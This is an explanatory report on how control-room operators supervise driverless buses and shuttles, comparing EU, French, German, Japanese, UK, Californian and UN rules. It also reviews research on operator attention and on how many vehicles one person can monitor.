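# Remote supervision of driverless shuttles and buses: what control-room operators can and cannot do

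## What a control room for driverless vehicles does

A control room for driverless vehicles is a staffed office from which people watch and support buses, shuttles or taxis that have no driver on board. The staff follow the vehicles on screens, talk to passengers, respond when a vehicle signals that it cannot continue, and send colleagues to the roadside when a problem has to be dealt with on site. In most bus and shuttle services, software in the vehicle, not the staff, controls the steering and brakes. The person in the control room, called the remote operator, can give the software information, permission or an instruction, or order the vehicle to stop.

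That software, with its sensors and computers, is the automated driving system. It steers, brakes, accelerates, watches the road and chooses manoeuvres in real time, while others set the destination and timetable. Engineers build each system, and authorities approve it, for a limited set of roads, speeds and weather, called its operating domain. Within that domain, the system must work without a human driver. The standards body SAE International ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and vehicles of this kind are Level 4. The domain can be very small. According to *Robot bus*, a page by the local transport operator Nysse, the robot bus in Tampere, Finland, runs between two stops at no more than 25 km/h.

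Researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot handle every traffic situation that a driver in the vehicle can, according to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026). A person therefore has to help when a vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle in the middle of a trip.

In a trial, a safety driver usually sits on board and can take over the controls at once. This was still the case in Hamburg late in 2026, when the Volkswagen subsidiary Moia and the city's transport company Hochbahn were each running ten automated buses with safety drivers, according to dpa-AFX's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. If the software misjudges a cyclist, the safety driver can brake. Without a safety driver, nobody can brake that quickly, so the system has to deal with every sudden danger itself, including its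 own failures. The control room takes over the slower parts of the safety driver's work, such as judging an odd situation or reassuring a passenger.

Two European services removed their safety drivers, or won permission to, in 2026. Tampere's line 301 did so on 24 June, as Tamminen announced in *Driverless robot bus* (2026) and MTV Uutiset's *Robottibussit ajelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* confirmed that day. Passengers can reach the control room over an audio and video link or, if the sound fails, by an emergency phone in the cabin. The contract with Remoted, the company that runs the bus, was valid until 15 November 2026, according to the City of Tampere's *Autonomous transport trial now starts with a charge* (2025). It is unconfirmed whether the line has run since then. In Stavanger, Norway, the road authority approved an eight-metre bus for service without a safety driver.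 Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) reported that service would start later in July, but this is also unconfirmed. A representative with no driving duties was to stay on board and help passengers.

Control rooms are partly meant to save money. According to the trade fair IAA Transportation, the Tampere project aims to move safety staff out of the vehicles and into a control room where they can watch several vehicles at once, which should lower the cost of each vehicle.

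### Three layers of driving

What a remote operator can usefully do depends on how much time they have. European rules for approving automated vehicles divide driving by timescale, and the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a guidance document on what remote staff do, builds on this division.

The operational layer runs in milliseconds and covers the small steering corrections that keep a bus in its lane and the braking that avoids a sudden hazard. The tactical layer runs in seconds and covers choosing a lane, judging whether a gap in traffic is long enough, and overtaking. The strategic layer covers the route, stops and timetable, and is not part of the driving task.

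The layers matter because people take time to react. A shuttle at 25 km/h covers about seven metres every second, and the French ministry puts the average time to decide to react to danger at one second. Even if an operator is already watching the screen and has an instant and perfect picture, the shuttle travels about seven metres before the operator does anything. The software on board has to handle anything that must happen within that distance.

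The upper boundary is less precise. The ministry puts it at ten or twenty seconds, and notes that ten seconds of warning at 30 to 50 km/h is roughly a hundred metres of road. It also considers the operator's reason for acting. Telling a bus to turn off at the next junction because of a hazard ahead is tactical, while skipping a stop for commercial reasons is strategic, even in the middle of a trip. The two tests can give different results. For example, a fire reported two kilometres up the road is a hazard, but it leaves the operator minutes to choose another route. The ministry concedes that in-between cases exist and leaves them for later analysis.

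### Monitoring, assistance and remote driving

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body linked to SAE, published definitions of the main remote activities in 2023. The French ministry reproduces them and maps them to the layers.

Remote monitoring is continual oversight of a vehicle from beyond line of sight. For example, an employee is monitoring when they watch the camera feed as a shuttle pulls away from a stop, without intervening. Because monitoring changes nothing, it has no time layer of its own. It gives staff the situational awareness they need for any later action.

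Remote assistance belongs to the tactical layer. When the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage, a person elsewhere gives it information or advice so that the trip can continue. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane, the operator sees on the cameras that the other lane is clear and permits the bus to pass, and the software then steers. In Stavanger, the bus needs the control room's permission to overtake or change lanes.

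Remote driving means performing part or all of the driving task from a distance in real time. If the same van were in the way, a remote driver would use a wheel and pedals to steer the bus round it. The ministry's table places remote driving on the operational layer, unlike assistance. A remote driver also does tactical work, because they have to choose the gap and the line.

Strategic work is called dispatching. A dispatcher puts a vehicle into service by switching on its automated driving system, and decides where and when it goes.

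These definitions turn on what the human does. Shi and colleagues, whose group comes from German research institutes and industry, look inside the vehicle's software instead. They divide the automated driving system into three stages:

- **Sense.** The software takes in data from cameras and from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It works out where the bus is, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will move.
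- **Plan.** It selects an action such as waiting or overtaking, then a path for that action that avoids collisions, then the speeds along the path.
- **Act.** A controller turns path and speeds into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

An operator is assisting when their input enters at the Sense or Plan stage, and driving when it goes to the controller or directly to the steering and brakes. For example, if a bus has stopped in front of a dark patch on the road, the operator may report that the patch is only a shadow, which is input to Sense, or approve a path round it, which is input to Plan. In both cases the system can still check the input, plan again or override it.

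A steering wheel on the desk therefore does not prove that the operator is driving. Shi and colleagues imagine an operator who turns the wheel to show that the bus should go round an object. The software treats the turn as an answer to a question and then plans its own way, so this counts as assistance even though it looks like driving. The criterion is cleaner than one based on the operator's hands, but an inspector who visits the control room cannot apply it without knowing how the vehicle's software treats the signal.

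An order to stop fits awkwardly into both schemes. Both define assistance as helping a trip continue, yet one of Shi and colleagues' examples is an operator deactivating a defective vehicle, which ends the trip. An earlier framework by Wolf and co-authors, which Shi and colleagues review, puts such acts in a separate category called remote intervention, which includes starting a vehicle's run, ordering a safe stop and sounding the horn. French and European rules use "remote intervention" more broadly, for most of what the consortium calls assistance. When an operator orders a stop and the software does the braking, the system still performs the driving task, so the order fits better under assistance than under driving.

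The two schemes also differ on monitoring. The consortium lists it as a separate activity, whereas Shi and colleagues treat it as part of the other two, arguing that people watch effectively only when they know what they have to detect or react to. In their account, a remote driver must watch all the time, but a remote assistant who has approved a manoeuvre may look away while the bus completes it, provided the bus stays inside its operating domain.

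That proviso matters because the operator's permission can weaken the vehicle's own protection. If the operator tells the system that it can drive through an area where it had detected an object, the system may ignore the object, and outside its operating domain it can no longer avoid collisions reliably. Shi and colleagues require the operator to keep watching until the bus is through.

Even an operator who is only watching can affect the driving, because zooming or turning a camera that the automated driving system relies on changes what the system can detect. The French ministry suggests allowing this only while the vehicle is stationary, unless the operator has separate cameras whose movement doesn't affect the driving.

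### How the vehicle stops itself

When the automated driving system cannot go on, it brings the vehicle to a stop in what is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. European rules require the system to perform this manoeuvre when it reaches the edge of its operating domain, and to warn the remote operator if the service has one.

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state in which that manoeuvre ends. The vehicle may leave this state only after the system's self-checks or a person, on board or in the control room, has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

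A service without a safety driver depends on this pair, because the bus has to stop whether or not anybody is watching its camera feed. Much of the control room's work begins after the bus has stopped.

### The room and the people in it

A remote operator's desk looks much like others used to supervise traffic. Monitors show camera images of the street and the cabin, along with each vehicle's condition and its position, typically on a map. Alerts mark the vehicles that have reported a fault or need a decision. The operator can talk to passengers over a voice link, and may have a mouse, buttons or, as in the example above, a steering wheel.

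The operator works from a processed picture rather than a direct view. Computers on the vehicle compress the sensor data for the wireless network, and software at the desk unpacks it and may join several camera pictures into one. The operator's input also passes through software on its way back to the vehicle. In one arrangement that Shi and colleagues mention, the operator enters a few points on the road and the software connects them into a path. Processing can introduce errors into both the picture and the instructions.

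European rules set minimum equipment requirements for services whose safety depends on a remote operator. The vehicle must have cameras that let the operator assess the situation inside and outside, an audiovisual link that passengers can use to call, and powered doors that the operator can open remotely.

One person could do everything in a service with a single shuttle. A larger fleet may justify dividing the work among a remote operator, a dispatcher, passenger-service staff and field staff who go out to the vehicles. France also provides for a supervisor, who checks that the operators follow procedure. How far to divide the work depends partly on qualifications, since French law requires anyone who intervenes remotely to hold a driving licence for the vehicle's category, and an operating company will want to know which of its staff need one.

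Drawing on ordinary driving, the French ministry proposes that a single remote operator should keep all the information and controls that one person would need together in the second or so it takes to react to danger, because two people handling the same vehicle might make inconsistent decisions. If two vehicles are in trouble at the same moment, each can go to a different operator.

By this test, the operator dealing with a hazard keeps the close-up camera view and the task of approving any change in the system's operating mode. Others can handle timetable changes, conversations with passengers and calls with the police or road managers, since none of these has to happen at the speed of a driver's reaction. The ministry presents these answers as a first attempt and finds boarding hard to assign. On an ordinary bus, the driver is responsible for people getting on and off. On a driverless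 bus, a second person could watch the doors, since this requires different camera views from watching the road and the bus is presumably standing still, but that person would then share responsibility for the moment of departure.

The test also provides little information about handovers. If a passenger reports smoke to a service agent, only the remote operator can act on the report, and the bus keeps moving while the agent passes it on.

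Field staff handle tasks that cannot be done remotely, such as repairing a sensor, helping a passenger in person or getting a stranded vehicle off the road. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, European rules allow a person outside the vehicle to drive it with a handheld control, provided they stay within ten metres and keep the vehicle in direct sight.

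## What the rules let an operator do

Under EU approval rules, an operator in a control room may not drive the vehicle, however good the cameras and the connection are. By contrast, someone who stands beside a stranded bus and steers it with a handheld control is driving it. Two kinds of law determine what the control-room operator may do instead. Vehicle approval law governs what manufacturers build, including which commands a control room can send, while traffic and transport law governs who may send those commands and what qualifications operators need.

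### The European Union's six tasks

The main EU text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, sets the conditions for type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. It applies to driverless vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and to automated parking.

The regulation calls the remote operator a "remote intervention operator". If the manufacturer's safety concept includes such a person, they may do six things from a distance, provided it is safe:

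- activate, restart or deactivate the automated driving system;
- ask the system to start a minimal risk manoeuvre;
- confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes, while the vehicle is at a standstill;
- after a minimal risk manoeuvre, ask the stationary vehicle to move itself to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h and with whatever capability it has left;
- choose or change the route or the stops;
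- help passengers in specified situations.

The operator "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle", and the system continues to perform the driving task throughout.

Under the standstill condition, an operator can approve an overtaking manoeuvre only after the bus has stopped. If the cameras show a delivery van blocking the lane two hundred metres ahead, the operator can send the bus down another street or order it to stop. To overtake, the bus has to stop behind the van, propose a way round and wait for the operator's decision. The bus in Stavanger, which needs permission to overtake, would have to stop every time if its control room worked from this list.

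The limit of 6 km/h is roughly walking pace. At that speed, a damaged bus that has to travel fifty metres to clear a junction will take about half a minute, with the software still steering.

The definition does not require the person in this role to hold a driving licence or to keep watch. It applies only where the safety concept relies on such a person, so the role need not exist at all. The regulation leaves member states free to regulate traffic and the safety of local transport services, so most of the rules about people are national.

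The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation. The amendment entered into force on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). It mostly covers automated parking. It lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year only for parking systems, so driverless buses approved under the small-series scheme still face it. It does not change the definition of the remote operator.

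The amendment makes one change that affects control rooms. It drops the timescales of milliseconds and seconds on which the French ministry based its three layers. Operational functions are now very small changes in steering, braking and acceleration, and immediate reactions to avoid a crash. Tactical functions are perceiving the surroundings and deciding on manoeuvres, such as whether, when and at what speed to overtake.

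Human reaction times have not changed, so the layers still describe what an operator can do in time. The legal boundary, however, now depends on the kind of decision. This weakens the ministry's proposal to set the upper boundary at ten or twenty seconds, because the EU text no longer defines tactical functions in seconds.

### France and Germany

France regulated the role a year before the EU did. Decree 2021-873, which the French Ministry for Transportation quotes in its guidance, lets an authorised person outside the vehicle activate or deactivate the system. They may also instruct the system to perform, modify or interrupt a manoeuvre, or acknowledge (approve) one that the system has proposed. They may instruct the navigation system to choose or change the route or the stops.

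This goes further than the EU list, because the decree's definition contains no standstill condition. A French operator may interrupt an overtaking manoeuvre that has already begun, whereas the closest command on the EU list is to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. However, the EU list includes helping passengers, which the French definition omits. An EU-approved bus running in France has to satisfy both texts, so the more restrictive one presumably applies to each command.

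Besides the driving licence, a French operator needs a formal authorisation under an order of August 2022.

Germany starts from the operator's duties. The Road Traffic Act calls the role the technical supervisor and reserves it for a natural person, who can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres while it is in service. To release a manoeuvre is to unlock one that the vehicle would not carry out on its own. Section 1f obliges the supervisor to act in four situations:

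- When the vehicle indicates an alternative manoeuvre, the supervisor assesses it. They release it if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic.
- When the vehicle signals that someone should switch off the automated driving system, the supervisor does so at once.
- When the vehicle reports on its own technical condition, the supervisor evaluates the report and takes any safety measures needed.
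- When the vehicle has entered a minimal risk condition, the supervisor contacts the passengers immediately and takes the necessary safety measures.

Each of the technical supervisor's duties begins with something the vehicle does, so the supervisor need not watch constantly. The implementing ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026, likewise provides that a vehicle within its approved area should need contact with the supervisor only in exceptional situations.

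Before a service starts, the vehicle's keeper, typically the transport company, must prove that a supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres at any time and anywhere in the operating area. If this can no longer be guaranteed, the authority must withdraw its approval of the area. A company could therefore lose its permission to run the service if part of the route has no mobile coverage.

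The rules for trials are stricter. A test permit for a driverless vehicle requires a technical supervisor to be on site and monitor the vehicle permanently, so a German company cannot use a trial to learn how buses perform when no one is monitoring them.

The ordinance also requires much higher qualifications than France does. A technical supervisor needs an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering. They must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold the licence for the vehicle's class and pass a reliability check. Anyone with more than three penalty points fails the check.

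An experienced bus driver would usually not meet the first of these requirements, but the supervisor may delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train these delegates at least once a year, and each course ends with a practical examination that includes simulated breakdowns. A delegate who releases manoeuvres also needs the right class of licence. A German control room could therefore consist of one engineer and a team of former drivers.

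None of this covers remote driving, for which Germany has a separate ordinance.

### Japan, the United Kingdom, California and the UN

Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023, under the name "specified automated operation". A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who sits on board or at remote monitoring equipment. The supervisor is not a driver and needs no driving licence, but the company must train them.

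Japanese law is unusual in making a working monitoring link a condition of every trip. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and end automated operation immediately if it is not. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the fire service and send staff to the scene. Under German law, the supervisor responds to a signal from the vehicle.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates licensed operators for vehicles that travel without a responsible person on board. These operators are responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The Act does not list permitted commands, and it leaves staff qualifications to regulations. A separate part of the Act provides permits for automated passenger services, which can cover taxis, private hire vehicles and buses. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the permits forward to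 spring 2026 and implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. On a strict reading, a bus does not meet this definition while an operator watches it continuously, ready to press a stop button. Such a service could still run, because passenger permits also cover trials of vehicles that are still under development. But a company that wants its bus to count as self-driving cannot rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes in real time.

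California's definitions separate advice from driving. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department was aligning its definitions with those of SAE International, which distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. In its order to adopt the revised testing rules, the department uses "conventional mode" only for a driver who is physically in the driver's seat.

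The order also defines an "avoidance area", a place that emergency officials want driverless vehicles to avoid. Officials send an electronic message with the boundaries, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for as long as the officials specify. The 2018 rules for driverless testing, which the revision updates, required a remote operator to hold the licence for the vehicle's class and the manufacturer to monitor every vehicle's status continuously.

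The newest text applies most widely and is the vaguest about operators. The UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted a regulation on automated driving systems at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules. The adopted text, numbered 185, covers buses, cars and lorries. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation before it takes effect, so this one was not yet in force in October 2026.

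According to a proposal for a second version, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one term, "remote termination". Under the proposal, the UN's experts would define monitoring, assistance and intervention and decide which of them the regulation covers. The working group had already tried and failed to agree on definitions for its guidance. A proposed correction in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would give "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" the same meaning, that the system needs support with tactical functions while it performs the entire driving task. This is close to the EU's approach, but it doesn't specify which commands an operator may give.

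| Jurisdiction | Who may act | Permitted acts | Duty to watch | Licence or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Remote intervention operator, if the safety concept includes one | Six listed tasks; no driving | None in the definition | None in the definition |
| France | Authorised person outside the vehicle | Activate or deactivate; order, modify, interrupt or acknowledge a manoeuvre; change route or stops | None in the decree's definition | Driving licence for the vehicle's category, plus authorisation |
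| Germany | Technical supervisor and trained delegates | Release manoeuvres; deactivate; contact passengers | Not constant, but must respond to the vehicle's signals | Supervisor: technical qualification, manufacturer's training, matching licence. Delegates: three years' experience, annual training, and a licence if they release manoeuvres |
| Japan | Supervisor of specified automated operation, on board or remote | End the operation; send help after a crash | Must check that the monitoring equipment works | Company training; no driving licence |
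| United Kingdom | Permit holder; later also licensed operators | No list in the Act | Licensed operator must detect and respond to problems | Left to regulations |
| California | Remote staff of the manufacturer | Assistance in SAE's sense; directing the fleet out of avoidance areas | Continuous monitoring of vehicle status (2018 testing rules) | Licence for the vehicle's class (2018 testing rules) |
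| UN regulation | No definition of the role | Support with tactical functions (proposed guidance) | No definition of monitoring | Left to national law |

### Which acts count as intervention in France

The French licence rule applies only to acts that count as remote intervention. The Ministry for Transportation went through the functions of a control room one by one in its 2024 guidance to determine which acts count. The guidance is not binding, and the ministry states that the guidance does not commit it to a position, so an inspector or a court could decide differently.

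Under the ministry's test, remote intervention means that the operator acts on the automated driving system without taking over the driving task from it. If the operator only watches, or acts on another part of the vehicle, that is in principle not remote intervention.

An operator who monitors battery charge or a sensor's condition on a screen is not intervening. The system should detect its own faults, and neither the French nor the EU definition of the driving task includes checking the vehicle's condition. If the operator sees a fault and orders a stop, the order is intervention, but the monitoring that led to it is still a separate, unregulated step.

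**Lights and doors.** Cabin lighting, heating and doors are not part of the driving task, even when they work automatically, so anyone the company authorises may control them. The EU does count making the vehicle more conspicuous as part of the driving task, which covers exterior lights, indicators and the horn. An operator who instructs the system to sound the horn, or approves the system's proposal to do so, is therefore intervening.

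**Police and emergency services.** A police officer who waves a bus to the side of the road has no link to its software and does not act on it. The bus has to recognise the signal and respond by itself. If the officer rings the control room and the operator then stops the bus, the operator has intervened and bears the responsibility. Similarly, the software either interprets an electronic message from a fire engine alone or refers it to the operator, who decides. Asking a road manager to raise a barrier is not intervention, because the request does not act on the vehicle.

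**Change of operating mode.** Some systems work under different rules in different conditions. For example, a bus might be allowed to turn left only in good weather. A system should recognise the boundary between these conditions by itself, but a designer may want a person to confirm the change of mode. Confirming or ordering the change counts as intervention, because it lies between two actions the decree names, switching the system on or off and approving a manoeuvre.

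**Camera zoom** is the hardest case. Zooming a camera that the software also uses affects the automated driving system, so it looks like intervention. But the decree refers to instructions about manoeuvres, and zooming is not a manoeuvre. Perception is also part of the driving task, which the system is supposed to keep.

The ministry's proposal to allow such camera adjustments only at a standstill avoids the contradiction, because the system is then inactive. It becomes active again once the camera has returned to the setting the software requires. Zooming under these conditions is not intervention, but any instruction the operator gives as a result is. Zooming with a separate camera is not intervention, even while the vehicle is moving. Manufacturers told the ministry that such functions were not yet available in practice. The 2026 amendment supports the ministry's caution, because the EU's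 definition of a tactical function now explicitly includes perceiving the surroundings.

If the manufacturer has designed a roadside sensor, such as one on a lamp post, to be part of the automated driving system, acting on it counts as intervention. Switching the mobile connection that carries the operator's commands is also intervention. The ministry advises against giving operators many such tasks, which add to their mental load and open new routes for cyberattacks. A connection too poor to carry the operator's instructions is a serious failure that calls for a safety action.

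**Ramps and loading equipment.** Operating an automated wheelchair ramp is not part of driving, so it normally doesn't count as intervention. It does count if the same command also moves the vehicle. The ministry's solution is to use separate commands for the ramp and the departure.

Changing how many alerts the vehicles send, or which come first, is not intervention, because it resembles a software update and nobody can do it in real time as a response to the vehicle. By contrast, judging the seriousness of an incoming alert is closely tied to the operator's decision.

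Talking to passengers is not intervention, and neither is dropping a stop for commercial reasons. Both can lead to an instruction that is.

An act that falls outside the legal definition of an intervention may still be dangerous. French law has a wider category of safety tasks, and the people who perform them need authorisation under the service's safety management system. Closing the doors on a passenger's arm, for example, is not legally an intervention, but the company must still have covered that risk in its safety case.

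### Why an overriding instruction is not driving

Under the ministry's test, the automated driving system performs the whole driving task at every moment, even when an operator's instruction takes precedence over the vehicle's plan.

An instruction differs from a direct command in that the software still does the driving. Suppose a bus is waiting behind a van and the operator tells it to go round. The operator has overridden the decision to wait, but the software still has to find a path, check for oncoming traffic, choose the speed and brake if a child steps out. In the ministry's reading, the system takes the instruction into account, carries it out while keeping people safe, and remains responsible for the manoeuvre. It would not have that role if a remote driver were steering.

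In Germany, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires the software to validate any manoeuvre a technical supervisor specifies, and the vehicle must not carry it out if doing so would endanger anyone. The software decides whether to execute the manoeuvre based on its own evaluation of the traffic on the spot. A German operator can therefore tell the vehicle how to continue when it would otherwise hold back, but cannot make it carry out a manoeuvre the software has rejected as unsafe.

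The legal position is still a little awkward. The EU definition of the driving task includes planning manoeuvres, and an operator who orders a bus to overtake has done some of that planning. Under the rules, however, the system is deemed to still be performing the task, and the operator is forbidden to drive. This is workable for assigning responsibility, but it leaves out the operator's share of the planning.

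The safety researcher Philip Koopman criticizes the distinction on different grounds. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he judges an operator's role by whether their decisions can hurt someone on the road, not by whether they have a steering wheel. He argues that what companies call advice is sometimes a life-and-death driving decision made by a person far away.

Koopman's example starts from a 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a robotaxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. He asks what would have followed if the car had first paused and a remote operator had told it that it was OK to pull over. He suspects few people would hold that operator completely blameless.

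The German safeguard would not necessarily have helped in that case. Validation works only if the software can detect the danger, and a vehicle that has failed to recognise a person underneath it has no basis for rejecting the operator's instruction. The same weakness appears when an operator tells a bus to ignore an object that turns out to be real. Koopman is right that the legal label is a poor guide to the harm an operator can do. The label is still useful for establishing that the manufacturer has to build a vehicle that can steer and brake safely without the operator's help.

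### What a manufacturer has to prove

If the vehicle has to operate without help, the approval authority needs evidence that it does. The manufacturer's application to the European Commission's scheme must set out when the vehicle requests an operator, how the two communicate, and how the design prevents unauthorised people from intervening. The French Ministry for Transportation's summary of the regulation's annexes also lists the operator's expected role and the warning the operator receives for each type of failure. The operating manual must explain how the operator should respond to these warnings.

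The annexes deal with the ways in which the human part can fail:

- **The operator is absent.** The scenarios used for the assessment should include a missing operator. A bus that asks for help and gets no answer has to remain safe.
- **The connection fails.** The scenarios should include hazards that arise from the remote equipment, wherever the vehicle's abilities depend on it. The authority must also check how the manufacturer's safety analysis treats a lost connection.
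- **The operator is mistaken.** The safety analysis has to cover errors and misunderstandings by the operator. It also has to cover the reverse case, in which someone misunderstands the operator's reaction.
- **The operator overrides the system.** The tests must include this situation, along with the design of the operator's interface.

These demands differ in strength. A test of overriding is compulsory, whereas the authority checks for the operator's mistakes in the manufacturer's analysis. Going by the ministry's summary of the annexes, a bus could pass without anyone having sent it a wrong instruction on a test track. For authorities that want to go further, the Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance on interpreting the regulation. According to JRC (2025), an addendum from early 2025 covers remote management, and a later one covers authorities' own tests.

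German examiners may cause artificial faults in the equipment and take the vehicle outside its intended operating domain. They must check every dangerous scenario the manufacturer has identified, at least in simulation and under at least three combinations of conditions. Road tests in real traffic are also compulsory. Germany also requires a yearly practical examination for delegates, whereas the EU's vehicle approval does not test people.

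Once the service is running, the evidence comes from records. EU rules require the vehicle's event data recorder to store every request the system sends to the operator and every request or input the operator sends back. An investigator can see, for instance, that a bus sent a request for help at 14:02:10 and received an answer 45 seconds later. These entries do not include the picture on the operator's screen, which the investigator would need to judge whether the answer was reasonable.

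The German list includes the number and times of released manoeuvres, the times the system was switched on or off, the vehicle's position and the weather. Under the ordinance, only the Federal Motor Transport Authority and the competent local authority may receive the stored data, and only to check whether the company still meets the conditions of its approval.

The EU rules also require manufacturers to report incidents. Two kinds involve the control room: interactions with the operator that relate to a major failure of the system or the vehicle, and system failures that lead to a request for intervention. Both involve a failure. A bus that stops behind parked vans and sends requests for permission twenty times a day is working as designed, so the recorder stores its requests, but they fall into neither category.

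## Watching the fleet: screens, alerts and how many vehicles one person can supervise

If one bus generates twenty requests a day and each takes three minutes, its operator is busy for an hour and has little to do for the rest of the day. The company can have the operator watch the camera pictures continuously, in the hope of catching trouble the software has missed, or assign other work, including more buses, until an alert appears. German law permits the second arrangement in regular service, and the promised savings largely depend on it.

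Operators start to miss things when they watch for a long time, but if they have not been following a scene, they need time to work out what they are looking at.

### Lapses and cold starts

Much of the evidence on lapses in attention comes from drivers. Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl (2021), in *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, cite a simulator experiment by Greenlee and co-authors in which people rode in a highly automated car for 40 minutes. Over time, they reacted more slowly and recognised far fewer hazards. An operator's shift lasts much longer, and an operator at a desk has less to keep them alert than someone in a car, because they feel no movement and may hear nothing of the street.

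Operators are also prone to distraction during quiet periods. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, cite the rail disaster at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, where two trains collided on a single-track line and twelve people died. The train controller had been playing a game on his phone instead of managing traffic.

With alerts, operators don't have to watch the screens constantly, but they may have to respond without knowing what is happening around the vehicle. *Autonom und unfallfrei* (Dix, Helmert and colleagues, 2021), a psychological analysis of the German technical supervisor's job, reviews studies of drivers who had to take over from an automated car. These drivers needed five to eight seconds to perceive their surroundings and more than 20 seconds to understand the scene, especially what other road users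 were doing. A shuttle at 25 km/h covers about 140 metres in 20 seconds, so an operator who hasn't been following the situation can only help a vehicle that has already stopped or can safely carry on alone. The EU's standstill condition for approving manoeuvres is consistent with this limit.

Stopping can also cause delays and danger. Dix and colleagues imagine a driverless vehicle halted by roadworks in stop-and-go traffic, waiting for permission to cross a solid line. While the supervisor assesses the oncoming traffic, a queue forms behind the vehicle, and the drivers in it become more inclined to overtake dangerously. Each additional driverless vehicle that needs its own permission makes the queue longer.

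Alerts also have a more basic limit, because they only cover problems the software can detect. If the software misreads a scene but registers no uncertainty, no alert appears. An operator who is watching might notice the mistake, but given the reaction times described earlier, usually too late to prevent a collision. Continuous watching is more useful for catching slow errors, such as a bus that stays put after the lights have changed or heads towards a flooded street.

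Operators still have to do some watching even in a service that runs on alerts. An operator who is following a bus through an area outside its operating domain is not available for any other bus.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's working knowledge of what is happening around a task, what it means and what will happen next. The usual definition comes from a 1995 model by Endsley, which has three levels:

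1. Perceiving the relevant elements, such as the road layout, signs and other road users.
2. Comprehending what those elements mean for the person's goal.
3. Predicting how the situation will develop.

Each level depends on the one below. Suppose a van is blocking a bus's lane. The operator perceives the van and a cyclist behind the bus. They comprehend that the van is unloading and that the cyclist will also have to go round it. They then predict that the cyclist will be beside the bus just as it pulls out. An operator who misses the cyclist on the rear camera cannot make that prediction.

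Mutzenich (2022), a doctoral thesis on how long remote operators need to build situation awareness, treats it as inevitable that they will be less aware of the situation than someone in the vehicle. Dix and colleagues give some idea of the errors to expect. In one experiment, drivers' estimates of an oncoming vehicle's speed ranged from 50% too low to 13% too high. In another, estimates of distance differed by up to 29% depending on whether the observer sat inside a car or on a chair next to it, a position Dix and colleagues compare to sitting at a control-room desk.

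Errors of this size matter when an operator has to judge a gap in traffic. A car 100 metres away travelling at 50 km/h will arrive in about seven seconds. An operator who thinks it is travelling at 25 km/h will expect it in about fourteen, and may approve an overtake that the bus doesn't have time to finish.

Awareness also takes effort to maintain. Dix and colleagues cite a study of search-and-rescue robots in which operators spent 30% of their time solely on finding out what was going on around the robot. A remote supervisor has to do this again each time they switch buses.

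Several of the experiments below measure awareness with a questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Participants rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much they could supply and how well they understood the situation. The score is understanding − (demand − supply). The ratings are quick to collect, but they measure how aware people felt, so someone who didn't notice a cyclist would have no reason to give themselves a lower rating. A second questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, measures workload by asking about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed.

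### How many vehicles a person can watch

Earlier estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to twelve. Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University argue in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) that the range is wide because most studies mixed watching with intervening, and interventions vary widely in length and difficulty. They therefore tested watching without intervening. Their 24 participants decided which vehicles needed help and passed those to an imaginary colleague.

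Each participant did four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. Each vehicle appeared as a video of a simulated drive around Coventry, and the videos played side by side on a single 50-inch screen. Each video had a coloured border showing the vehicle's own assessment of risk, a text message explaining stops, and a timer that ran while the vehicle was stationary. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a long stop designed to tempt the participant to intervene. It might request help, stay still after a light had turned green, or stop for no stated reason.

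Situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and participants monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage, calling for help that the vehicles did not need.

The paper's abstract and the press release disagree about the result for nine vehicles. According to the abstract, participants could manage temporary surges of up to nine without a significant loss of performance. The press release, Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), states that performance "dropped considerably" at nine and gives five as the number one person can safely monitor. The abstract deserves more weight because the paper was peer reviewed, but it supports nine only for temporary surges, not for a whole shift.

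The press release also reports that participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. They were mostly judging vehicles that had already stopped, so this figure doesn't show how quickly someone could stop a moving bus.

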